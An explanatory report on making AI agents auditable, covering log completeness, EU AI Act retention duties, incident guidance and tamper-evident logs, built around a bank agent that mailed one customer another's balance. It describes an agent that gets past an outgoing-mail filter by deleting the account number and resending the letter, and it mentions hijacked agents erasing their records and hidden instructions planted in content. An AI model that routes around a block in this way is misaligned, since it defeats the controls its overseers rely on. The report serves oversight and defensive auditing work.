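Common names make logs easier to read, but they don't determine how much a log has to contain. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to define this precisely. In their main example, which is very close to the bank's, an agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email for a human operator. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have.

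Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. A system is accountable if an auditor can determine whether it followed the rules and who is responsible if it didn't. It is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do so. Auditing is the examination of that evidence. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

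They write an auditor's verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and each part depends on one condition.

| Part of the verdict | Condition | Auditor's question |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | What happened? |
| c, the context | Lifecycle coverage | At what stage of the job, and after what else? |
| ν, "comply" or "violate" | Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rule? |
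| r, the responsible party or chain | Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? |
| σ, the protection on the record | Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? |

Suppose the bank required every lookup to include a customer number. A complete verdict would be that the sub-agent searched by surname alone (s), on its first attempt at a routine letter (c), in breach of that rule (ν), on behalf of the correspondence agent and employee 4417 (r), as recorded in a log that nobody could have altered unnoticed (σ).

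Nian and colleagues consider all five conditions necessary, because a log can fail any one of them while meeting the others. It might list every action but no approvals, or have every field but be stored in a file that any administrator can edit. They rate integrity on a four-step scale, from no protection to digital signatures. Without integrity, the other four conditions are of little use, because someone may have changed the evidence.

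They don't claim to have proved that five conditions are enough. They treat privacy as a limit on how organisations collect evidence, not as a sixth condition, but they don't work out how to reconcile detailed logs with laws that require companies to keep as little personal data as possible.

Each condition has at least one measure, and a run counts as auditable if the relevant measures reach thresholds that the organisation sets. The paper gives no guidance on where to set these thresholds. If a supplier calls its agent "auditable" in this sense, the bank learns very little unless the supplier also provides the thresholds and the list of rules it has in mind.

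### A log that is 90% complete

Two of the measures apply to the actions themselves. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the log contains for each logged action.

Suppose one instance of the bank's agent sends six letters in an hour. Each letter takes a database lookup, a layout request and an email, which makes 18 tool calls. Two of the letters are about missed payments, so an employee reads and approves both, bringing the total to 20 relevant actions. The harness logs all 18 tool calls but neither approval. The bank wants five fields for every action (time, agent, action, arguments and result), but the six lookup entries are missing the arguments.

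```
coverage = 18 / 20                         = 90%
fidelity = (12 × 5/5  +  6 × 4/5) / 18     = 93%
```

Both figures look acceptable, but the missing arguments are the search terms, so the log can't show that the sub-agent searched by surname. Fidelity weights every field equally and doesn't count the two actions missing from the log.

In practice, the bank couldn't calculate the coverage from this log, because it doesn't show how many actions are missing. The bank could count the lookups in the database's log and the emails in the mail server's, but for the approvals it would need a record from whatever screen the employee used.

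The bank's rule for letters about missed payments is "no email without approval". An auditor who checks the log for the two letters finds two emails and no approvals. The employee did approve both, but the log would look the same if the agent had skipped the approval step, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rule. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record, and they count this as a possible audit result alongside "comply" and "violate".

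They prove a general version. Let F(π) be the fields that an auditor needs to check a rule π, and let S(π) be the steps that could supply them, of which there must be at least one. If L is the log, then:

```
If some field f in F(π) is missing from L at every step in S(π),
then π(L) = undecidable.
```

The result follows from the definition. An auditor can decide a rule only if the log contains every field the rule needs, and a field that is missing at every relevant step isn't in the log. The paper calls this "not a deep result", but it means that if the bank's log doesn't record approvals, logging more tool calls won't make any rule about approvals decidable. If three of the bank's ten rules mention approval, an auditor can decide at most seven.

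The definition is a little stricter than an auditor would be. If one rule required approval and also banned emails after six o'clock, an email sent at nine would break it whether or not anyone had logged an approval. The bank can avoid this problem by splitting the rule in two.

A more serious limit is that the framework covers only rules that software can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires approval". Nian and colleagues leave out rules that depend on meaning, and their examples include a rule against disclosing information that could identify the customer. The rule against including another customer's data, which the wrong letter broke, is much the same. The bank can partly enforce it with a mechanical rule, such as the account-number check on outgoing mail. To apply that mechanical rule afterwards, an auditor would need the text of the email or the result of the check.

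### Blocked attempts, refusals and retries

A log that records only completed actions can hide how an agent arrived at them. In another version of the email example in *Auditable Agents*, a policy check blocks the agent's first email. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. Nian and colleagues point out that if the log contains only the database query and the sent email, an auditor can't tell a clean run from a retry that got round the policy.

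Something similar could happen at the bank without any bad intent. Suppose the outgoing mail filter blocks a letter because the account number doesn't belong to the recipient. The agent receives this as an error message, deletes the account number and sends the letter again with the other customer's balance still in it, and the filter lets it through. A log of completed actions would show the bank only one letter with a wrong balance. If the log also included the blocked attempt, the bank would see that the filter had caught the mistake seconds earlier and that the agent had then deleted the account number that revealed it.

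Refusals are easy to miss because they may involve no tool call. If an employee asks for a letter to be sent to an address that isn't on file and the model declines, neither the database nor the mail server records anything. The employee might then reword the request or try other instances until one complies. The refused requests would appear only in logs of the model's input and output or of the harness's steps.

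Retries can also make the log wrong about what happened outside the harness. If the mail server takes too long to answer, the harness may record a failure and send the letter again. The first letter may have been sent despite the timeout, so the customer may have received two copies. The bank should log both attempts and compare them with the mail server's record.

Logging blocked attempts is also useful before anything goes wrong. If a filter that normally stops one letter a week stops ten the day after a model update, somebody should look at the update.

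According to Nian and colleagues, current traces rarely show retries, fallbacks, approvals or handoffs as separate phases. They measure this gap by the share of phases the log shows and by the amount of work in the phases it omits, since a log that shows 90% of the phases could be missing one step or a thousand. They acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Explicit markers may help. For example, the bank's harness could write one entry when it starts checking whether a letter needs approval and another when it finishes.

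The OpenTelemetry conventions help only a little here. A failed operation should carry an error type, but the only predefined value is "other", and software makers can choose their own wording for anything more specific. One might label a blocked email "policy_denied" and another "403", and the bank would have to know to search for both.

### Evidence that better logs are practical

Nian and colleagues group the possible measures by when they apply and give separate evidence for each stage. Before an agent goes into use, engineers can look for gaps in its code. While it runs, software can check and record each action. Afterwards, investigators can try to reconstruct what is missing from the log.

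For the first stage, a program called Agent Audit scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings. It classed 269 of them (44%) as critical, but only 134 were in its highest confidence tier. Nearly two-thirds of the findings involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan did not measure logs, so its findings are only indirect evidence about them.

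The count of 617 may also be far higher than the number of real faults. When a later version of the same program scanned OpenClaw, it automatically classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false alarms. Most of those arose because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions, so the rate may be different for the six projects.

For the second stage, a program called Aegis sits between the model and the tools it calls. It allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record of the arguments, the output and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so the bank's employees wouldn't notice the delay.

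Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set chosen for the test. It also raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which could matter more to the bank than the delay. At 2,000 letters a day and three tool calls per letter, the same rate would mean about 72 false alarms a day. A bank that wanted only the records could let calls through and log what the policy would have decided.

For the third stage, Nian and colleagues tested a method that leaves a hidden statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. Someone with the key can later use the pattern to tell which agent wrote each part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of the tokens (the word fragments that models work with) to the right agent.

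In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, the method attributed 22–24% correctly, compared with 0–4% for other methods. If 22–24% is a simple share of correct answers, guessing among four to six agents would do about as well, and the bank shouldn't discipline anyone based on such attributions.

This kind of recovery also takes preparation, because the pattern has to be in the text from the start. The pattern might show which agent wrote the paragraph with the wrong balance, but not which record the sub-agent had looked up. If the search terms were never logged and left no trace elsewhere, no later analysis can recover them.

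Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and say that independent tests would strengthen their case. They examined only open-source projects and didn't fully audit any working system. The timing result is the most useful for the bank, because it makes it hard to argue that detailed logging would slow an agent down. It doesn't show what the logs would cost to store or who would read them.

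### The Auditability Card

The paper also proposes an Auditability Card, a short form with six questions about a system's records. Nian and colleagues partly filled one in for Aegis. The last column has the answers for the bank's imperfect log from the example above, assuming the log is an ordinary file.

| Question | Aegis | The bank's log |
|---|---|---|
| Which relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls with full arguments, output, time and policy decision | Tool calls, but lookups without search terms |
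| Which phases does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls; no delegation chains | Completed calls only |
| Which rules can software check from the record? | Configurable mechanical rules | None that depend on approval |
| How much of the chain of responsibility does it show? | The immediate actor and session; the rest only in part | The agent and sub-agent, but no approver |
| What protects the record from changes? | Signatures and linked hashes | Nothing |
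| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | Staff would have to use the database's and mail server's logs |

The bank could add this card to its in-house system card, next to the field that lists where the logs are. If it had answered the third question before putting the agent into use, it would have found the approval problem while it was still easy to fix. Nian and colleagues want agent frameworks to generate part of the card automatically from their settings. A generated card describes only how someone configured the logging, so the bank should also run a test job and check the entries it produces.

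### Records of decisions made before the run

Even a complete action log begins only when the agent starts work, so it can show that the correspondence agent was running under version 7 of its card, but not who decided to put that version into use when only version 6 had been tested. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record that starts with the original training data and continues through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular job), testing and deployment.

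Much of this record comes from software. Training programs can log when fine-tuning started, which version of the data it used and what the test results were. Deployment tools can log when a model went live, for which users, and with which prompts and settings. Ojewale and colleagues want people's decisions in the same record, so that staff don't have to search for them in emails and tickets. An approval event records an authorisation, a risk waiver records a temporary or limited exception to the normal controls, and an attestation records a statement, for example that testing is complete. Each includes the person responsible, what it applies to, and the reasons given or the statement made.

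In one of the paper's two scenarios, a bank fine-tunes a chatbot called BankGPT on old customer-service transcripts. The chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. Without an audit trail, investigators would have to piece together the model version, settings and approvals from several systems and people's memories. An audit trail would let them list every event for that deployment around the date of the advice, though they would still need to interview staff and study other logs to find out why the customer got bad advice.

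All events share a small set of fields, including the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, the data and the deployment. Industries can add their own requirements, such as an approval before every deployment. *Auditable Agents* deals with mechanical rules of this kind. Compliance with this one can be checked from the log because the log includes approvals.

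Nian and colleagues rate the proposal highly for protecting evidence but object that it tracks a model's lifecycle rather than an agent's work. It defines events for fine-tuning and deployment, but not for sub-agents, retries or individual tool calls. They describe the two frameworks as complementary, and both would help explain the bank's letter. The action log shows that the sub-agent searched by surname. The audit trail would show who approved version 7, and whether that person signed a waiver for the missing tests or overlooked them.

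The bank can't fill in the earliest part of the trail itself, because it rents its model and the training records belong to the supplier. For such cases, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies exchange signed references and short summaries instead of raw logs. An auditor could then confirm that both companies' records refer to the same model version without reading the supplier's confidential data.

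Ojewale and colleagues use their open-source library to show that existing tools can produce such a trail, but leave studies with real auditors and developers to future research. The part of the library that monitors a running model limits sensitive content by logging hashes of requests and responses, with a short preview of the text as an option. The bank could use a hash to confirm that a saved copy of a letter matched the one the model had produced. It would still need to keep the text somewhere, because it couldn't recover the letter from the hash.

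## How long logs are kept and who may read them

To find out how another customer's balance got into the letter, the bank needs the text its agent read and wrote. That text is full of names, debts and account numbers, so at 2,000 letters a day the log soon becomes a second copy of the mortgage database. EU law sets a minimum retention period for some AI logs, while data-protection law pushes companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it.

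### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies its logging duties only to "high-risk" systems. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, and these include the identity of the people who checked each result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to decide what level of traceability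 suits the system's purpose, so it could argue that an entry such as "record lookup, succeeded" is enough.

Article 19, which the independent site artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26, also on the European Commission's site, sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so the bank wouldn't have to keep the layout service's log. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can override both duties. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of their documentation under financial-services law, so the bank should check those rules before choosing six months.

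The Act has a different rule for documentation than for logs. Providers must keep a system's documentation for ten years, as the software vendor Flux Point Studios points out. An investigator who arrived in the second year could therefore find a full description of the agent but no record of what it did.

According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that those policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

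### Which agents the Act reaches, and when

The European Commission applies the Act's rules for AI systems to agents rather than treating them as a separate legal category, and the logging duties cover only agents that count as high-risk. When the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, but that estimate predates today's agents.

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The list includes evaluating employees' performance and assessing whether people are creditworthy, so the logging duties would apply to an agent that scored mortgage applicants. They probably don't apply to the correspondence agent, because writing to a customer about a payment she has already agreed to isn't on the list.

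Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which can change. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't help if the advertising promotes those uses. A company that starts using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. If the bank told its mortgage staff to ask the correspondence agent which applicants could afford a loan, the bank could acquire logging duties without changing any code. The guidelines are a draft and won't bind the courts, but they give the bank a good reason to word the purpose field on its system card carefully.

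None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26.

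A high-risk system already in service on the new start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A bank could therefore launch a loan-scoring agent in November 2027 and at first have no duty to log it. If a new model counts as a significant change, an agent whose model changes every few months might soon lose the exemption.

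### The logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, is still in preparation. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as containing common capabilities, requirements and an information model (a shared structure for log records). Organisations are meant to use it with a risk-management system. Voting on an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026), ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the standard had reached its final draft by June, and StandICT.eu still listed it as a final draft in September.

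A European draft, EN 18229-1, refers to it and is closer to the AI Act. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft has requirements for implementing logging, for the events that deployers need to monitor a system, and for using risk management to choose which events to log. If the draft is harmonised under the Act, as intended, authorities will presume that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

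Companies can decide what logging is "appropriate" by starting from risks. If the bank's staff had listed "mixing up two customers" as a risk, they would have had an obvious reason to log the search terms and the returned record's number. If they hadn't thought of that risk, the same procedure could have left both out of the log, so the bank shouldn't record only the events on its list of risks.

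### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance on deploying agents responsibly, using technical and non-technical measures. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to act responsibly. At the bank, these might mean limiting the sub-agent's access to mortgage customers, naming a sponsor, filtering outgoing mail and teaching employees to check a draft. Retention isn't one of the four parts, but the bank could hardly hold an employee accountable for approving a letter after deleting the record of the approval.

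Conventus Law considers the framework's risk areas particularly relevant to financial institutions and their back-end service providers, which would include the layout service.

The American guidance deals with what to do when an agent goes wrong. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, contains ten voluntary practices from the US standards institute and two security agencies. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to deployers. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that it especially concerns unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. ("SI" is the agencies' term for what most people call AI.)

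The fifth practice is "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence". The agencies' next practice is shutting down unwanted activity, and the two can conflict. If the bank switches off the second instance as soon as the customer calls, it may lose a prompt that existed only in the harness's memory. If it leaves the agent running while staff copy the evidence, the agent may send more wrong letters. Taking away the agent's permission to send email would avoid both problems.

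The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that are discarded after a job. Any log stored on such a machine would be lost with it, so the harness should send each entry elsewhere immediately. The agencies also recommend routing agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway, which can keep a record outside the agent's own machine.

The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromises the operator's rules or controls. If an attacker's hidden instructions caused the action, the agencies count it as instructed. The bank therefore couldn't use a log without content to decide whether a wrong letter was a control incident, because the log wouldn't show what the model had read.

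General security advice favours keeping logs for longer than the AI Act's minimum. A joint cybersecurity advisory reported by Security Magazine recommends keeping critical logs for at least a year. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA wants US federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they could use the logs during an attack. The bank would not meet that standard if it kept a year of logs that its staff could not search.

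### What storage would cost the bank

Suppose the bank's agents write 2,000 letters a day on 250 working days, or 500,000 letters a year. Each letter produces 20 log entries, each 1 kilobyte (KB) without content. Each letter also takes five calls to the model, with prompts that average 60 KB. The request, the customer's record, the draft and the other new text come to 40 KB, and the finished document is 200 KB.

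| What the bank keeps | Per letter | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Entries without content | 20 KB | 10 GB |
| Entries, new text and the finished document | 260 KB | 130 GB |
| Entries, every prompt in full and the finished document | 520 KB | 260 GB |

If plain storage costs 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year of the fullest version of the log costs $6.50 a month. A service that made all of it instantly searchable might charge a hundred times as much, or $650 a month, which is still small for a bank.

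Agents that work for longer can be far more expensive to log, because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model with every request. Suppose a coding agent makes 500 requests in one turn, and each adds 2 KB to the prompt:

```
new text only:           500 × 2 KB              =   1 MB
every prompt in full:    (500 × 501 / 2) × 2 KB  ≈ 250 MB
```

At 1,000 such turns a day, saving every prompt in full would take 250 GB a day, most of it repeated text. The company could save only the new text and rebuild each prompt later, as long as it also recorded every point at which the harness shortened the conversation. Since this would avoid most of the storage, cost is only a weak reason to discard content.

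### The case for logging everything

An organisation chooses its log fields before it knows what will go wrong, and it can't later retrieve information it didn't log. Running the job again may not help, because the model may write a different letter the second time and the customer's record may have changed.

Faults can also take months to appear. A customer may not notice a wrong balance until she gets her annual statement. The June letter took its wrong account number from a March note, so the bank would need the text of the March run to explain the error.

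Full records also protect people. Suppose the log shows only that employee 4417 requested the letter. A manager may assume that she typed the wrong customer number, and she has no way to prove otherwise. If the log includes her request, it shows that she typed the right one. The bank also has to tell the other Mrs Okafor, whose balance went to a stranger, what was disclosed, and it should find out whether the same fault exposed anyone else. That means searching the content of thousands of other letters.

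### The case for logging little

Keeping less data in the log limits what a thief could steal. A complete log would hold half a million letters a year, the records they were based on and any passwords that employees had pasted in by mistake. Much of this data is also in the customer database, which has access rules that took years to refine, but the log may be in a tool that every engineer can open. A thief could also use the log to learn which requests the bank's filters block.

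A full log also records employees in unusual detail. An ordinary access log shows that someone opened an account, while the agent's log also shows how she phrased her request, how many attempts she needed, and whether she asked how to apologise for her own mistake. A manager could use this to rank staff, although the bank collected it to investigate faults. If employees expect that, some will stop asking the agent for help and others will use a private chatbot that the bank doesn't log, so the fuller log would cover less of the work.

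EU data-protection law requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires. The possibility that data might be useful one day is a poor justification for keeping it. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act confirms that data-protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act, so a company can't use its logging duties to justify keeping everything.

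A court may order a company to hand over any logs it keeps. These could include unsent drafts and requests that the model refused, which may look bad out of context. Courts can also override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025 a US judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had deleted.

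The two sides disagree more about keeping text than about keeping small structured fields. The customer number the employee supplied, the surname the sub-agent searched for and the number of the record that came back take up a few hundred bytes and are enough to explain the wrong letter. The bank has a good case for keeping them for at least a year. Whether to keep full prompts is a harder choice, because they are the best evidence of hidden instructions or a balance left over from another job, but they also contain most of the private material.

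### Compromises and what each one loses

Redaction software removes names, account numbers and other personal details before the harness saves an entry. In the case of the wrong letter, simple redaction would leave the investigator unable to tell the two customers apart, because both would become "[NAME]" and both balances "[AMOUNT]". If the software instead gave each customer a consistent code, the investigator could see that the agent asked for customer A and received customer B, but not that both were called Okafor, which is the reason for the mix-up. To recover the names, the bank would need a table linking codes to people, and it would have to protect that table as carefully as the original data.

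Logging hashes in place of content would prevent investigators from finding hidden instructions. If the bank kept only the hash of a customer's letter and deleted the scan, the investigator could not find out what the letter had told the agent to do. Hashes don't always hide content either. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes to find the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this for anyone without the key.

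With tiered retention, an organisation keeps different parts of the log for different periods. The bank might keep full text for 30 days, search terms and record numbers for a year, and times and identifiers for seven years. This suits complaints that arrive quickly, like the one about the letter. It would defeat the investigation of the March note, because the text of the run that produced it would be gone by May. If the agent were high-risk, the bank would also have to check that it wasn't deleting anything after 30 days that the AI Act required it to keep for six months.

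The bank can also keep the full text but require readers to give a reason and a case number, with the system recording who read what. That should discourage managers from browsing employees' questions. But if the suspect were the administrator who manages the access records, they would see that someone had opened the relevant entries and might delete other evidence. Someone outside the administrator's team should therefore hold the access records for sensitive cases. Access records also can't show what a reader did with the text after copying it.

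A hold suspends routine deletion after an incident. The October guidance recommends setting severity criteria in advance and creating a channel for reports from affected outsiders, and the bank could use both to decide when a hold starts. A hold can't recover deleted records, so if the bank keeps logs for only 30 days, it would come too late for a complaint that arrived on day 45. A hold can also be too narrow. If the bank froze only the second instance's records from the day of the letter, it could lose the earlier run in which another instance saved a template with a balance in it. It is safer to freeze the records of everything the template's copies did over several weeks, ask the layout service to do the same, and release whatever proves irrelevant.

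### Who may read a log

Most people who work with the bank's agents don't need the text. Engineers looking for a slow tool can use times and error types. The sponsor needs counts of letters, corrections and complaints. An investigator needs the text, but usually only for one letter and the jobs connected to it. If the bank stored the text separately, as OpenTelemetry recommends, it could give each group different access.

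Using software to read the logs still raises the problem of surveillance. If the bank used an AI system to rate employees' performance from their requests, that system would be on the AI Act's high-risk list, even though the correspondence agent isn't. Once the rules apply, the bank would have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system, and keep its logs too.

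Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to cooperate with regulators. Under the 2026 amendment, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can request documentation through the authority that supervises AI products. That authority can obtain it from the provider or deployer. The Commission's AI Office can order companies it supervises to retain data. It supervises many systems whose supplier also developed the underlying model, but it wouldn't supervise an agent that a bank built on another company's model.

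People whose data was mishandled have the weakest access to the logs. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the October guidance for leaving victims exposed. The guidance includes a practice on coordinating with affected parties, but it is voluntary, and the evidence stays with the organisation whose agent caused the harm.

In the EU, customers also have a legal right to information about how a company has used their personal data. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer could find out when and why staff had consulted his data, but generally not which employees had done so. The other Mrs Okafor could presumably ask the same about the sub-agent's lookup. The bank could get the time from the database's log, but it could explain why the sub-agent had read her record only if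 it had kept the request, which was for a letter to someone else.

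## Whether the log itself can be trusted

The log at the bank shows that the sub-agent searched for "Okafor" and received record 20871. But the harness wrote those entries, and the bank is also investigating the harness. Before relying on the log, the investigator needs to know that nobody has changed it, that it is complete, and that its entries were true when written. A log can have any one of these properties without the others.

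| Property | How it could fail at the bank | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since writing | An engineer edits the search terms after the customer complains | A hash of the original entries, kept where the engineer can't reach it |
| Complete | The harness never logs an email that the agent sent | The mail server's own log |
| True when written | The harness logs an approval that nobody gave | A record from the system where employees approve letters |

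Tamper evidence deals only with the first row of the table. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that companies often present tamper-evident logs as audit trails.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep their log in an ordinary text file, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. The paper recommends restricting who can write to the log and using append-only or tamper-evident storage.

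With append-only storage, the harness's account can add entries but can't change or delete them, so a hijacked agent can't erase the record of what it did. The database's owner can still lift the restriction, edit an entry and put the restriction back.

A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry's content together with the previous entry's hash. Here are three entries from the bank's log, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

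```
Entry  Content                             Previous hash  Own hash
1      Sub-agent searches for "Okafor"     0000           a41f
2      Database returns record 20871       a41f           7c02
3      Agent emails customer 20817         7c02           e95b
```

Suppose an engineer wants to hide the mix-up and changes 20871 to 20817 in entry 2. This changes the entry's correct hash from 7c02 to 31d8. If the engineer leaves the old hash in place, it doesn't match the content. If the engineer replaces it with 31d8, entry 3 still has 7c02 as its previous hash, so the chain breaks there.

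But the engineer can also recompute entry 3, which gives it a new hash of b660. All three entries now agree, and a program that checks the chain will find nothing wrong. Only somebody who had kept a copy of e95b could tell that this was a different chain. The last entry is also easier to change than the others, because no later entry depends on it.

### Signatures, timestamps and anchoring

A digital signature prevents anyone without the private key from rebuilding the chain. But if the harness has the key, anyone who controls the harness can sign a false version too.

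It is safer to put a copy of the latest hash where the bank can't change it, which engineers call anchoring. The bank could send e95b to a timestamping authority, a company that returns a signed statement that the hash existed at that moment. The authority never sees the customer's data. The bank could instead use a transparency log, which is a public append-only list, or a blockchain.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a prototype that combines these methods and measures what each one adds. The recorder chains the entries and divides them into batches of 100. For each batch it builds a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, covers the whole batch. An auditor can check one entry against the root using about seven other hashes, without seeing the other 99 entries. The recorder links each root to the one before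 and publishes the result on a blockchain.

Researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions, including the last two. Plain logging and structured logging revealed none of the changes.

| Change to the log | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
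| Swapping two entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Showing different histories to different people | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain missed only changes to the last entry. The Merkle tree caught those because the recorder had already saved hashes for the whole batch. Only the published roots revealed a second, internally consistent history.

The full recorder took about 48 microseconds for a typical event and stored 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a secondary blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum's main one, at the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed. The bank writes about 40,000 log entries a day (2,000 letters with 20 entries each), so it would pay under a dollar a day on the secondary blockchain.

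The bank probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits. They think a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain where two parties can agree on one beforehand, and the bank and the layout service could name one in their contract. A public blockchain is more useful in disputes between organisations that never made such an agreement.

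A chain that nobody can change also seems to conflict with deleting customers' data on time. The recorder avoids most of this conflict by chaining only hashes and basic details such as the time and the tool's name. It encrypts the text and stores it separately, with a different key for each event, so the bank could give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. To erase an event, the bank destroys its key and destroys or replaces the key for the whole batch, because anyone with the batch key can work out the individual keys again. The chain still verifies afterwards. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies data-protection law.

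### Entries that never reach the log

Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee that the log is complete. The recorder numbers and links only the events it receives, so an action that bypasses it leaves no gap in the chain. They suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. This would make a bypass harder but not impossible.

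Log entries can also disappear by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a system that records every decision about an agent's actions in one append-only file. All the expected records were there when a single process wrote to the file, but when several wrote at once, some records disappeared without an error message.

| Processes writing at once | Records lost |
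|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Twelve lines were also torn, meaning only part of each record reached the file. The software that read the file skipped malformed lines without reporting them, so staff would have needed a separate check to find out that anything was missing.

The fix was a lock that lets only one process write at a time, and a command that makes the computer finish saving each record before it continues. In five repetitions with one, two, four and eight writers, Jing then found no losses, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The bank could have the same problem if its three instances and many short-lived sub-agents all write to one file. It might lose far fewer records than Jing did, since the loss depends on how often two writers collide. But if the bank computed its hash chain from the entries that reached the file, the chain would still verify,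 no matter how many entries had been lost.

A long log can also become slow to search. Some of the system's security checks searched the whole file, and at 50,000 lines finding the newest record took 164 milliseconds. Reading backwards from the end cut this to under one millisecond, but finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds. The bank would reach 50,000 lines in a day and a quarter, so it needs an index or a new file every day.

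### Why a verified log can still be incomplete

Zhao gives a short proof that no seal can establish completeness. Take the bank's rule that an employee must approve every letter about missed payments, and suppose that the only evidence is a log written and signed by the harness. Two different histories could have produced the same log:

```
             Letters sent   Letters in the log   Approved    Rule
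History 1    A, B           A, B                 A, B        kept
History 2    A, B, C        A, B                 A, B        broken
```

The log is identical in the first history, where the bank kept the rule, and the second, where the bank broke it. An auditor who reads only the log therefore can't tell which happened. Signatures and timestamps don't help, since they would cover the same two entries in both histories.

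The proof assumes that the harness can leave actions out of the log, so it doesn't apply if something independent, such as a mail gateway that every email has to pass through, would reveal a missing entry. With such a gateway, breaches are easier to establish than compliance. One email in the gateway's log with no matching approval in a complete approval log shows that somebody broke the rule, but the bank has to account for every email to show that nobody did.

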